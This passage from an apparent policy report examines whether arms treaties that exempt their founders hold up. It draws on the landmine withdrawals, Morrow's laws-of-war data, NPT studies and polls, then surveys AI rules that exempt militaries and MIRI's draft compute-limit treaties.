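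| London naval treaties | Those of the navies that accepted them | 0 | 0 | Japan walked out; war followed in 1939 |
| INF Treaty | Both founders' | 0.6 | 0.5 | The United States left after accusing Russia of cheating |
| CFE treaty | Both alliances' | 0.4 | 0.5 | Russia suspended it, then left |

On the 2024 scores, the imposed settlements average 0.7 and the mutual limits 0.35, so defeated states appear to have kept their promises better than states that accepted limits voluntarily. The gap comes largely from the perfect score for the settlements after 1945. In the thesis, that score falls to 0.5 and the gap shrinks from 0.35 to about 0.13.

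Lippert's own notes make the perfect score hard to defend. He says the Cold War "largely negated" the limits and that only those on Finland were generally respected. He still counts the settlements as successful because the defeated countries never attacked the Allies again. But Allied troops had occupied Germany, the Cold War then divided it, and NATO soon wanted West Germany to rearm. Any of these could explain the peace without the arms limits.

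The 1919 settlement was also one-sided. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers and banned it from having tanks, submarines or an air force. It described these limits as a first step towards limiting all nations' arms, a promise much like Article VI of the NPT. The victors did not accept comparable limits, and Germany complained of unequal treatment when it left the international disarmament conference in 1933. Hitler would almost certainly have rearmed anyway, but the broken promise gave him a respectable argument. Both settlements were unequal, so inequality cannot explain why one ended in war and the other did not.

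The coding has other weaknesses. Lippert classes the Montreux Convention, which regulates warships in the Turkish Straits, as creating a demilitarised area in his main analysis but as not creating one in his appendix. One of his combinations for success depends on the first classification. The Washington treaty stays out of the failing group only because of its clause on bases, which is an odd reason in a study of Europe because the clause concerned the Pacific.

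The four agreements in the failing group both had national limits and lacked a strong outside body, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. In the sample, only the two imposed settlements combined great-power rivalry, national limits and a strong outside body. Lippert found only a weak correlation between success and the authority that states gave to such bodies. The safest conclusion from his work is that mutual limits on great powers' forces have rarely survived when relations between those powers worsened.

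Elsewhere in the thesis, Lippert explains this by arguing that a treaty between rivals works like a contract, so a party can sensibly leave when its rival breaks the terms. A universal ban, he says, is meant to establish a norm, and leaving it in response to a violation may do more harm than good. His argument fits the INF Treaty, which the United States left over alleged Russian cheating, and the CWC, which no party left over Syria. It fits the recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty less well.

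### Bans that middle powers founded

Governments first tried to restrict landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the lawyer Natalie Nunn explains that under this rule members agreed on tighter requirements for marking and monitoring mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada therefore invited willing governments to negotiate one separately.

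The United States joined the final talks on the landmine ban in Oslo in September 1997, asking to keep mines in South Korea and to delay some obligations for nine years. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. The drafters of the CWC had also resisted an American exception, but President Bush gave way. One difference is that the chemical ban was going to cover the Soviet Union's successor, while a landmine ban would have restricted American forces in Korea without restricting North Korea's.

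In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Parties must immediately stop using, making, storing and transferring antipersonnel mines, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The treaty has no standing inspectorate, and parties mostly report on their own compliance.

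Even so, the treaty has changed what armies do. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. In 2025, clearance teams destroyed another 115,000 mines and cleared 163 square kilometres, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). But Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that at least 58 states and territories are still contaminated.

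The ban may also have influenced governments that never joined. The United States, for example, has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991. But it has also fought few wars in which it needed them, and it began sending them to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, which never joined either, has used them on a large scale there.

Norway led the negotiations for the next ban of this kind, the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some fail to explode until a civilian disturbs them. The ban restricted the militaries of some of its first members. Britain, for example, gave up weapons it had used in Iraq only five years earlier.

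The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The treaty lets members take part in military operations with states that haven't joined, a concession that mattered to America's allies. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) describes threats of further procurement and proliferation.

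The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021. It bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons. South Africa is the only founder that ever built any.

The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Unlike the NPT's recent conferences, it adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The parties agreed to create a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons but did not agree on how to fund it in the long term. In the declaration, they attack "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and call on all other states to join, as Jiji Press reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

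Consensus is much easier to reach when the states that would have to disarm are absent. The nuclear ban has had no withdrawals, but nearly all its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so it requires less of their armed forces than the landmine treaty does. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less acceptable in the countries that have them, which depends partly on public opinion there.

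### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines: Action Needed to Reinforce Ban*, 2025). Withdrawal takes six months, so the Baltic exits took effect in December and Poland's on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls the five withdrawals the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty had 166 parties before they left.

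All five border Russia and argued that its full-scale invasion of Ukraine had fundamentally changed their security. In March 2025 the Baltic and Polish defence ministers said their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons for defending NATO's eastern flank. Mines can slow an advancing army and channel it towards prepared defences, which matters to small countries with long borders and little room to retreat. Russia, which never joined the treaty, could use mines against them whether or not they stayed in it.

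UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) reports that speakers presenting the latest Landmine Monitor accepted that the withdrawals were lawful, since none of the five departing states was at war. They still called the withdrawals "deeply disturbing" because they were a retreat from the norm the treaty had established. At least 22 other parties also expressed concern, as did the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Many opponents of mines doubt that the weapons' limited military value justifies the harm, since mines kill and injure civilians long after a war ends.

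Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. It attributes the total partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The withdrawals can explain almost none of these casualties, because the first took effect only in the last days of 2025.

The critics' military argument is less convincing for the countries concerned. Their governments know the harm antipersonnel mines do to civilians, and they are planning for an invasion in which Russia would probably lay mines on their soil anyway. Military experts would have to judge whether antipersonnel mines would help much. Drones and anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, may serve some of the same purposes.

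Ukraine joined the treaty in the 2000s, and in July 2025 it announced it was suspending its obligations until the end of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension. Its ban applies "under any circumstances", wording taken from the CWC, and if a country is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war is over. Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* calls Ukraine's use of mines and its attempted suspension grave breaches of the treaty.

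The wartime rule was meant to stop members from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to, but it also gave Russia's other neighbours a reason to leave early. A government that waited for an attack could end up like Ukraine, having to either break the treaty or fight without mines. A stricter exit clause can therefore make members that fear an attack leave sooner.

### When the main rival stays outside

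The Mine Ban Treaty never restrained Russia, so the five governments' compliance did not depend on Russian compliance. In terms of the earlier inequality, they accepted the ban as long as they expected to lose little by having no mines when Russia had them. The invasion of Ukraine increased that expected loss, though neither the treaty's terms nor Russia's obligations had changed. Membership brought some diplomatic benefits, but they did not outweigh the larger expected loss.

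More than 150 other members stayed, and few of them expect a Russian invasion. This is roughly what reciprocity predicts. The withdrawals would be better evidence that the norm itself was weakening if countries without a threatening neighbour had also left.

Norway is an exception, since it borders Russia and belongs to NATO but decided to stay in the mine ban. It had also hosted the final negotiations in 1997, whereas none of the five countries that left had led them. Finland and Poland did not finish joining until 2012. A founder may feel more attached to a ban it helped create, or may have more reputation to lose. But Norway's land border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, so it may also have less need of mines. We cannot tell these explanations apart from one country's example.

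Nunn also says the landmine treaty ran into trouble because armies had relied on mines for decades before the ban. She contrasts it with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed on before the weapons became common and which the United States, Russia and China all joined. Timing may matter more than who founded the ban, but she presents the two cases as lessons for future rules, and the weapons also differ in usefulness. An army can easily do without a laser designed to blind people, while Finland's army had long considered mines important for defending its border.

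A founder can still have good reason to give up a weapon that its main rival keeps if the weapon matters little in their rivalry, or if it harms the founder's own civilians more than the enemy. Giving it up can also make the weapon less acceptable to other countries. But it gives the rival no military reason to do the same, and the founder's allies may abandon the ban when they feel threatened. The nuclear ban would face this problem if, for example, Pakistan considered giving up its arsenal while India kept its own.

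## What statistics and surveys show

No statistical study compares arms treaties that bind their founders with treaties that exempt them. There are too few such treaties, and they differ in too many other ways. Researchers have instead studied narrower questions, such as whether enemies show more restraint when both have accepted the same rules, and whether NPT members seek nuclear weapons less often than non-members. Pollsters have also asked ordinary people whether their country should disarm before others do. This work gives some support to the idea that shared obligations make restraint easier, but much less to the idea that exempting a founder does harm.

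### Wars between states that had accepted the same rules

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, collected data on how states treated their enemies in wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He published the results in his 2014 book *Order within Anarchy*. The figures here come from draft chapters in *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a set of seminar papers from New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice. They may differ from those in the book.

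Morrow split each war into pairs of enemies and dropped pairs that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria in the First World War. He looked at each pair's conduct in nine areas of the laws of war: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, the wounded, and declarations of war. He and his assistants rated each side on a four-level scale from full compliance to noncompliance, based on how serious and how frequent its violations were. Most of the analysis leaves out declarations of war, because the other side cannot answer a surprise attack with one of its own.

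Enemies tended to behave alike. In Morrow's 1,066 observations, which count each pair once from each side, the two sides' ratings matched in 580 and differed by more than one level in only 76. After one side's first violation, the other had about a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days, and a 95 percent chance within a month.

This would be expected if states answer violations in kind, but a brutal war might also push both sides into atrocities that neither intends as retaliation. Morrow corrected statistically for the effect of each side's conduct on the other's, and he accepts that the timing alone does not prove retaliation.

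These fast responses also depend on detecting violations quickly, so Morrow's results apply better to bans on using a weapon than to bans on owning one. An army usually knows at once that the enemy has gassed or bombed it, but the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for most of two decades.

He expected restraint to be more likely when both enemies had ratified the latest treaty in an area. The raw difference is small. States reached one of the two higher levels of compliance in 77 percent of cases where both had ratified and 70 percent of the others.

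Joint ratification had a larger effect on how strongly states responded to each other, which Morrow measured by how far a state's compliance fell as its enemy's got worse. For democracies, the response was 26 percent stronger when both sides had ratified than when neither had, and 162 percent stronger than when only the democracy had. The figures for autocracies were 43 and 117 percent. He concludes that a shared treaty does little by itself and works mainly by making each side expect the other to comply and to retaliate against violations.

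His tables also allow a rough comparison between equal and unequal obligations. Each case in the table below is one pair of enemies in one area of law. The gap is the difference between the two sides' compliance levels, and the combined score is their sum.

| Who had ratified | Cases | Average gap | Combined score (2 is best, 8 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 166 | 0.50 | 3.74 |
| One side only | 106 | 0.66 | 4.23 |
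| Both sides | 261 | 0.50 | 3.78 |

Results were worst when only one of the two enemies had ratified, which is the closest case in the data to an asymmetric treaty. The difference is statistically significant. But on this measure, states did about as well when neither side had ratified as when both had.

The comparison with the NPT is also loose, because the five nuclear-weapon states belong to it and the other parties agreed to their privileges. A state that refused to ratify a convention on prisoners stayed out of it, much as Russia stayed out of the landmine ban.

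In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton calls Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War the clearest illustration of the argument. About 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57 percent of Soviet ones. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, and the Soviet Union had not. Yet the Nazi leadership planned the eastern war as one of annihilation, so Soviet ratification would probably have saved few of those prisoners. If cases like this account for much of the poor record under one-sided ratification, hatred between the warring sides may explain more of that record than the missing ratification does.

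Two of Morrow's smaller findings are relevant to great powers. Stronger states committed slightly more violations than weaker ones, but this tendency almost disappeared when both sides had ratified. In most cases where one side behaved well while its enemy committed frequent, serious violations, the well-behaved side lacked the means to retaliate. Only seven cases looked like deliberate restraint, and nearly all of these concerned the treatment of the wounded. States rarely kept to a rule that their enemy was ignoring, which fits the earlier inequality for a state whose rival is exempt.

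### Why the ban on gas did best

Chemical and biological weapons have the best compliance record of the areas Morrow studied. At least one side committed a violation in only 23 of 102 pairs, compared with 79 of 85 pairs for prisoners of war and 88 of 90 for civilians. The treaties, especially the Geneva Protocol of 1925, may not be the reason for this better record.

Morrow has a different explanation. Any soldier can shoot a prisoner against orders, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it. Governments can therefore enforce a gas ban on their own troops, and the enemy can be fairly sure that a gas attack was deliberate. Where individual soldiers can easily break the rules, each side may mistake indiscipline for policy and retaliate. This advantage does not depend on whether the ban applies equally.

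The method also makes compliance look better than it was. If specialist histories did not mention that a state had used chemical or biological weapons, Morrow counted it as fully compliant, on the assumption that any state could have made some. A poor country that never owned a gas shell therefore got the same rating as one that kept thousands in storage.

Often only one side used these weapons, and both did in only nine of the 23 pairs with violations. Japan, for example, used poison gas extensively in China from 1937, and China had none to retaliate with. Japan had also not yet ratified the Geneva Protocol, so this case fits both the point about retaliation and Morrow's finding about one-sided ratification.

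One of his comparisons seems to show a large benefit from joint ratification. It covers the four areas in which commanders have the most control: chemical and biological weapons, ceasefires, conduct at sea and aerial bombing. Both sides complied fully in 57 percent of cases when both had ratified, and in 37 percent when neither had.

But no treaty on aerial bombing has ever taken effect, so all 80 bombing cases fall into the group in which neither side had ratified, and 60 of them involved violations. Of the other 39 cases in that group, 24 (about 62 percent) had full compliance on both sides, a slightly higher rate than in the cases with joint ratification. The simple percentages therefore do not show that ratification helped, though Morrow's main statistical model is less vulnerable to this problem because it allows for differences between areas.

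### Treaties may sort states instead of changing them

All these comparisons face the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised, which is that governments tend to ratify treaties they already intend to obey. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* tests for this with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. After accounting for unobserved reasons for accepting the article, it finds that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain governments, though arms treaties might differ from monetary ones.

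Selection is less of a problem for Morrow's theory than for most. He thinks ratification is useful because it shows an enemy how a government intends to fight, and the enemy can respond accordingly. He does not claim that ratification changes what the government wants.

Chilton points out that ratification becomes a poorer guide to what a government will do if powerful countries press reluctant ones to ratify, which is awkward for campaigners. Ratification also reveals little once nearly every country has ratified, as with the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which have 196 parties, and the CWC and BWC, which are nearly as widely accepted. On this reasoning, membership is most informative when a state could easily have refused, and great powers can usually refuse more easily than small ones. That is a reason to want founders to join a ban, but the theory does not require them to accept exactly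 the same terms as everyone else.

Chilton also questions how well the results will apply to future wars, because Morrow studied only wars between states, and most wars in recent years have been fought within states.

### The NPT's members and non-members

In the best-known statistical study of an arms treaty, a 2016 article, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu asked whether joining the NPT made countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, explains and criticises their method.

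Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Simply comparing members with non-members is misleading, because countries that want a bomb have good reason not to join.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with this by matching similar countries:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances.
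2. They paired a member in one year with a non-member that looked very similar, including in its estimated likelihood of ratifying.
3. They compared how often members and non-members in this matched sample sought or acquired nuclear weapons.

They estimated a yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons of 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members. If those chances stayed constant and each year were independent, about 11 percent of members and 50 percent of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within ten years. A country's decisions from one year to the next are not really independent, but the calculation shows how large the estimated difference is.

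CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that any study of this kind can establish cause. It describes three kinds of NPT member. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. The second wanted them but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then hindered it. In the third, a new government regretted its predecessor's decision to join but thought leaving would attract too much attention. The treaty constrains only the last two, but all three look the same in the data, and all have an incentive to claim they never wanted a bomb.

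Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a secret wish for nuclear weapons. A clean test would need countries to join the NPT at random, or a second history without the treaty. CSIS, borrowing a term from econometrics, suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question".

Nuclear programmes are also secret, so researchers disagree about when they began and ended. Because few countries have ever had one, changing the dates of two or three can alter a result. However, Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests suggest that an unmeasured factor would have to be very powerful to reverse their finding. Selection probably does not explain all of the nearly sixfold difference, but nobody knows how much it explains.

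A companion article, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, bases its argument more on how the treaty works. Safeguards make a secret programme easier to discover, which gives other states a reason and an opportunity to act. Companies that run nuclear power stations may also press their government to comply to avoid losing foreign supplies. CSIS accepts that inspectors have missed important sites, including a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But it thinks that without the treaty there would probably have been more proliferation, or at least proliferation that was harder to stop.

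If that is right, an unequal treaty can restrain the states it binds, which counts against the strongest claims about the damage inequality does. The study cannot show whether equal terms would have worked better, because the NPT has always been unequal and there is no equal version to compare it with.

### Counting treaties that have inspectors

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) used a database from Uppsala University in Sweden to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how closely anyone checks compliance. Treaties with independent verification rank highest, followed by those in which states report on themselves, and then those that only provide for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40 percent of the agreements, has no oversight.

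States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which has since expired.

These figures are useful as description, showing, for instance, that the BWC is far from unusual in lacking inspectors. But they came from a two-day research event, and they do not cover whether an agreement applied equally to its parties or how well it held up. The count also gives the CWC the same weight as a minor deal between two neighbours. One of the article's headings presents the result as 40 percent of "all regulated weapons", which a count of agreements cannot support.

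The categories also seem loose. The article lists the American–Soviet SALT agreements among the achievements of independent inspection, although each side verified them with its own satellites. Under the INF Treaty, the two governments inspected each other without an independent body.

Wan and colleagues say that verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that the most durable inspection systems appeared when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating. Both ideas are plausible, but totals for each decade cannot test either. Lippert's comparison was much smaller, but he did score how each agreement turned out.

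### What governments say at NPT conferences

Legitimacy is harder to measure than the number of ratifications. Barnum and Lo studied conference statements using Wordfish, a method that compares how often different texts use the same words, and found little sign of a widening split. Researchers have often used Wordfish to place political parties by their election manifestos.

The method is a reasonable way to see whether two groups are moving apart, but it can't show whether they were already too far apart at the start or whether a speaker thinks the treaty is fair.

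The failure of the 2026 conference doesn't clearly refute Barnum and Lo, because most of the disputes around it were between nuclear powers.

### What the public wants

Opinion polls come closer to measuring whether people care about equal terms. The most relevant one comes from the Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear weapons. It took part in the negotiations on the 2017 nuclear ban and then cast the only vote against it. In September 2020, researchers working with the Dutch polling company Kieskompas asked 1,603 adults when their country should join. The shares in favour were:

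- 59 percent for joining only when all nuclear-weapon states do;
- 49 percent for joining only when other European NATO members do;
- 48 percent for joining whatever other countries do;
- 13 percent for never joining.

The most popular condition for joining is that the states with nuclear weapons give them up too. It leads joining unconditionally by about 11 points, in a survey with a margin of error of up to 5.1 points. But respondents rated each option separately, and many must have agreed with options that contradict each other. Age also mattered, with 59 percent of people aged 30 or under willing to join regardless of what others did.

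People may also have chosen the same answer for different reasons. Some may not want their own country to accept limits while other countries remain free, as reciprocity would predict. Others may have seen a respectable way to support disarmament without having to do anything, since the nuclear powers have said they will never join. The researchers recognised both possibilities, but the survey cannot distinguish between them.

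A much larger survey found a similar mixture of attitudes. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, by Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, reports on a 2023 poll of 27,250 people in 24 countries. Herzog presented the results at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. According to the center's *Global Public Views on Nuclear Deterrence and Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), between 68 and 85 percent of people in each country supported joining the nuclear ban, but only 31 percent of all respondents supported unilateral cuts by the United States. In about a third of the countries, a clear majority wanted their own government to acquire nuclear weapons or build more.

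Herzog calls this an "if/then" attitude, in which people favour disarmament or deterrence depending on the threat they see. That is consistent with wanting restraint to be mutual, but the evidence is only indirect because respondents did not compare an equal treaty with an unequal one.

The survey also found little difference in support for the ban between the richer countries of the Global North and those of the Global South. If the public shared the grievances that Tannenwald attributes to non-nuclear governments, one might expect noticeably higher support in the South. Perhaps the sense of injustice is stronger among diplomats than among voters, or perhaps support was too high everywhere for a difference to show.

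Ploughshares' *Worldwide public opinion favors eliminating nuclear weapons* reports an earlier poll that described an equal treaty in more detail. Pollsters asked 19,142 people in 21 countries about an agreement under which every nuclear-armed state would disarm on a timetable, every other state would promise not to build the weapons, and monitors would check them all. Between 62 and 93 percent were in favour in every country except Pakistan, where 46 percent were in favour and 41 percent opposed. The poll didn't include an unequal version for comparison, so we can't tell whether respondents liked the equal terms, the monitoring or simply the prospect of a world without nuclear weapons.

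### How firm is this support?

Answers to such polls may change when people hear political arguments. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested this in an experiment that showed 1,219 Americans the US government's criticisms of the nuclear ban or information about what other groups thought of it. Both could shift opinion. The government's arguments, especially those about security and the treaty's design, did most to increase opposition to the ban, but they had little effect on people's underlying dislike of nuclear weapons.

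So a government that wants to keep an exemption can probably persuade some of its voters that a treaty is dangerous or badly written, even if those voters would like the weapons gone. The experiment varied who criticised the ban and how, but not whom the ban covered, so it cannot show whether voters would have objected to an exemption.

Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) describes an autumn 2023 survey of 5,002 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which respondents in every country also admitted to limited knowledge of arms control. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf argue in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025) that people judge treaties by simple ideas and take many of their cues from politicians and experts. They combined a survey in the same five countries with an experiment on such cues in the United States and Britain.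 This experiment also varied the message rather than the obligations.

Someone who has barely heard of the NPT is unlikely to have a settled view on whether it treats its parties fairly, and their answer may depend on how the question is worded. This makes it risky to read fine distinctions into the polls.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary whether an arms treaty or an AI agreement exempts its founders. Research on other subjects comes closer to testing this, but the results are mixed.

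One study asked American and Chinese participants whether their country should sign a treaty to cut emissions. On average, support fell in both countries when participants learned that the other country would not sign. Tingley and Tomz, who surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries, found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. Their respondents preferred to punish polluters with economic sanctions and public shaming, particularly if the polluters were breaking a treaty. The two findings are compatible, because people may become less keen on a treaty when a rival stays out and still not want to make their own country's restraint strictly conditional on the rival's.

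Arms control might produce stronger reactions, because a rival's weapons are a more direct threat than its emissions. Another experiment described an imaginary agreement with a foreign country and randomly varied whether that country broke its word and the topic of the agreement, with topics that included nuclear and biological weapons. How much participants wanted to respond in kind depended on the topic and on their general attitude to reciprocity. But the experiment tested reactions to a broken promise, and an exempt state has made no such promise.

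Trade research offers the closest test of equal rules. *Institutional Design, Information Transmission, and Public Opinion* reports two experiments on how Americans judge trade agreements, including their voting rules. Republicans strongly preferred agreements that gave the United States a veto, while Democrats preferred equal votes for all members. Both groups' views depended partly on how fair they thought the rules were and what they expected the United States to gain. A privilege that offends other countries may therefore help a founder's government win votes for an agreement at home, much as the Senate's conditions helped get the CWC ratified.

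A suitable experiment would show randomly chosen groups AI treaties that differ only in which armed forces they exempt. One version would exempt none, another would exempt all, and a third would exempt only those of a few great powers. Participants would need to come from both the exempted powers and other countries. Diplomats and military officers would be more informative than the general public, since they have far more influence over whether a country admits inspectors or punishes a violation. Even then, the answers would mostly show whether people would accept the treaty at first, whereas resentment of the NPT's inequality grew over decades.

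## Which AI rules and proposals exempt armed forces

The European Union and the Council of Europe have both written binding rules on artificial intelligence that exempt armed forces. The most detailed proposals for halting the development of more powerful AI would cover armed forces. They differ largely because the European rules protect people from faulty or abusive uses of AI, while the proposals are meant to stop anyone from building an AI that could destroy humanity.

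An AI agreement, like an arms treaty, can treat states unequally in whom it limits, whom it inspects and who governs it. A military exemption that lets every party's army do what civilians may not formally treats the parties equally, but it most benefits the states with the largest military AI programmes.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets safety and transparency duties for AI that companies sell or use in member states. Article 2(3), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies.

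The word "exclusively" matters because much military AI also has civilian uses. According to *Recital 24* in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, the Act covers a system that a company sells for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system once the police or an aid agency starts using it for non-military work.

The recital gives two main reasons for the exclusion. The first is that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. The second is that public international law already governs defence and is a more suitable framework for AI that uses lethal force. The second reason would be more convincing if states had agreed on a treaty about military AI, but for now they have only the general laws of war.

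Negotiators settled the exclusion late in their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The article predicts that other laws will limit the exclusion's effect, and that national security, which the Act leaves out, will be hard to separate from public security, which it covers. For example, an intelligence service and a police force might use the same surveillance software.

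The military exemption in Article 2(3) refers only to AI systems, but the Act also sets duties for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many products. The heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that sells such a model in Europe therefore seems to have these duties even if an army is one of its customers. A government that trained a model solely for its own forces would probably not have them.

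### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, with 46 member states. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, helped negotiate its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

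Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence contains three exemptions. Paragraph 2 says a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. Paragraph 3 exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. Paragraph 4 excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely.

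According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the wording of the defence clause from the Council's founding statute, which keeps defence out of everything the organisation does. The clause was therefore hardly a decision about AI. The report also puts some limits on the national security clause. Exempt activities must still comply with human rights treaties, and a system with both security and civilian uses remains covered for the civilian ones.

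Critics doubt that these limits will restrain anyone. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". SecurityWeek points out that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as a matter of national security. It quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who thinks the convention has so many caveats that it may be unenforceable.

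The critics are right that each government makes the first judgement about its own security. But the convention limits how governments treat people, and a state loses little protection if its neighbour's army ignores such rules. The exemptions therefore give no party a reason to abandon its own obligations, whereas a rival's exemption from an arms treaty might.

### Declarations and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

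Governments have also made rules specifically for military AI, but none are binding. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). On its last day the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. That December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons.

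Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, describes all three as coalitions of the willing built on "watered-down or abstract norms". She adds that the United States designed its declaration partly as a response to China. Countries have since become less willing to sign. At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries attending signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

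The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, were the best chance of a binding rule. The talks have run for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that earlier failed to ban landmines. The UN secretary-general wanted a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control and regulate the rest.

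The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva that November but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. More than 100 states had wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference only asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force.

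Accounts differ on who was responsible. Bot Mutiny emphasises Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blame both Russia and the United States.

The treaty that most states wanted would have bound every party's armed forces alike. All 128 parties had a veto, which let a major military power stop the others. Supporters could now negotiate elsewhere, as Canada and Norway did with mines and cluster munitions, but Russia and the United States would probably not join the resulting treaty. Such a treaty would also restrict only one use of AI, so an army could still train a model of any size as long as the model did not choose targets by itself.

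### Two drafts that would limit everyone's training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. It has produced two draft treaties to prevent this. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps much of that text but changes who would run the agreement.

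Both drafts limit how much computing may go into training a model:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it needs advance notice and is open to monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, it is free of oversight.
- Further training of models that already exist is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because training methods improve every year, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model.

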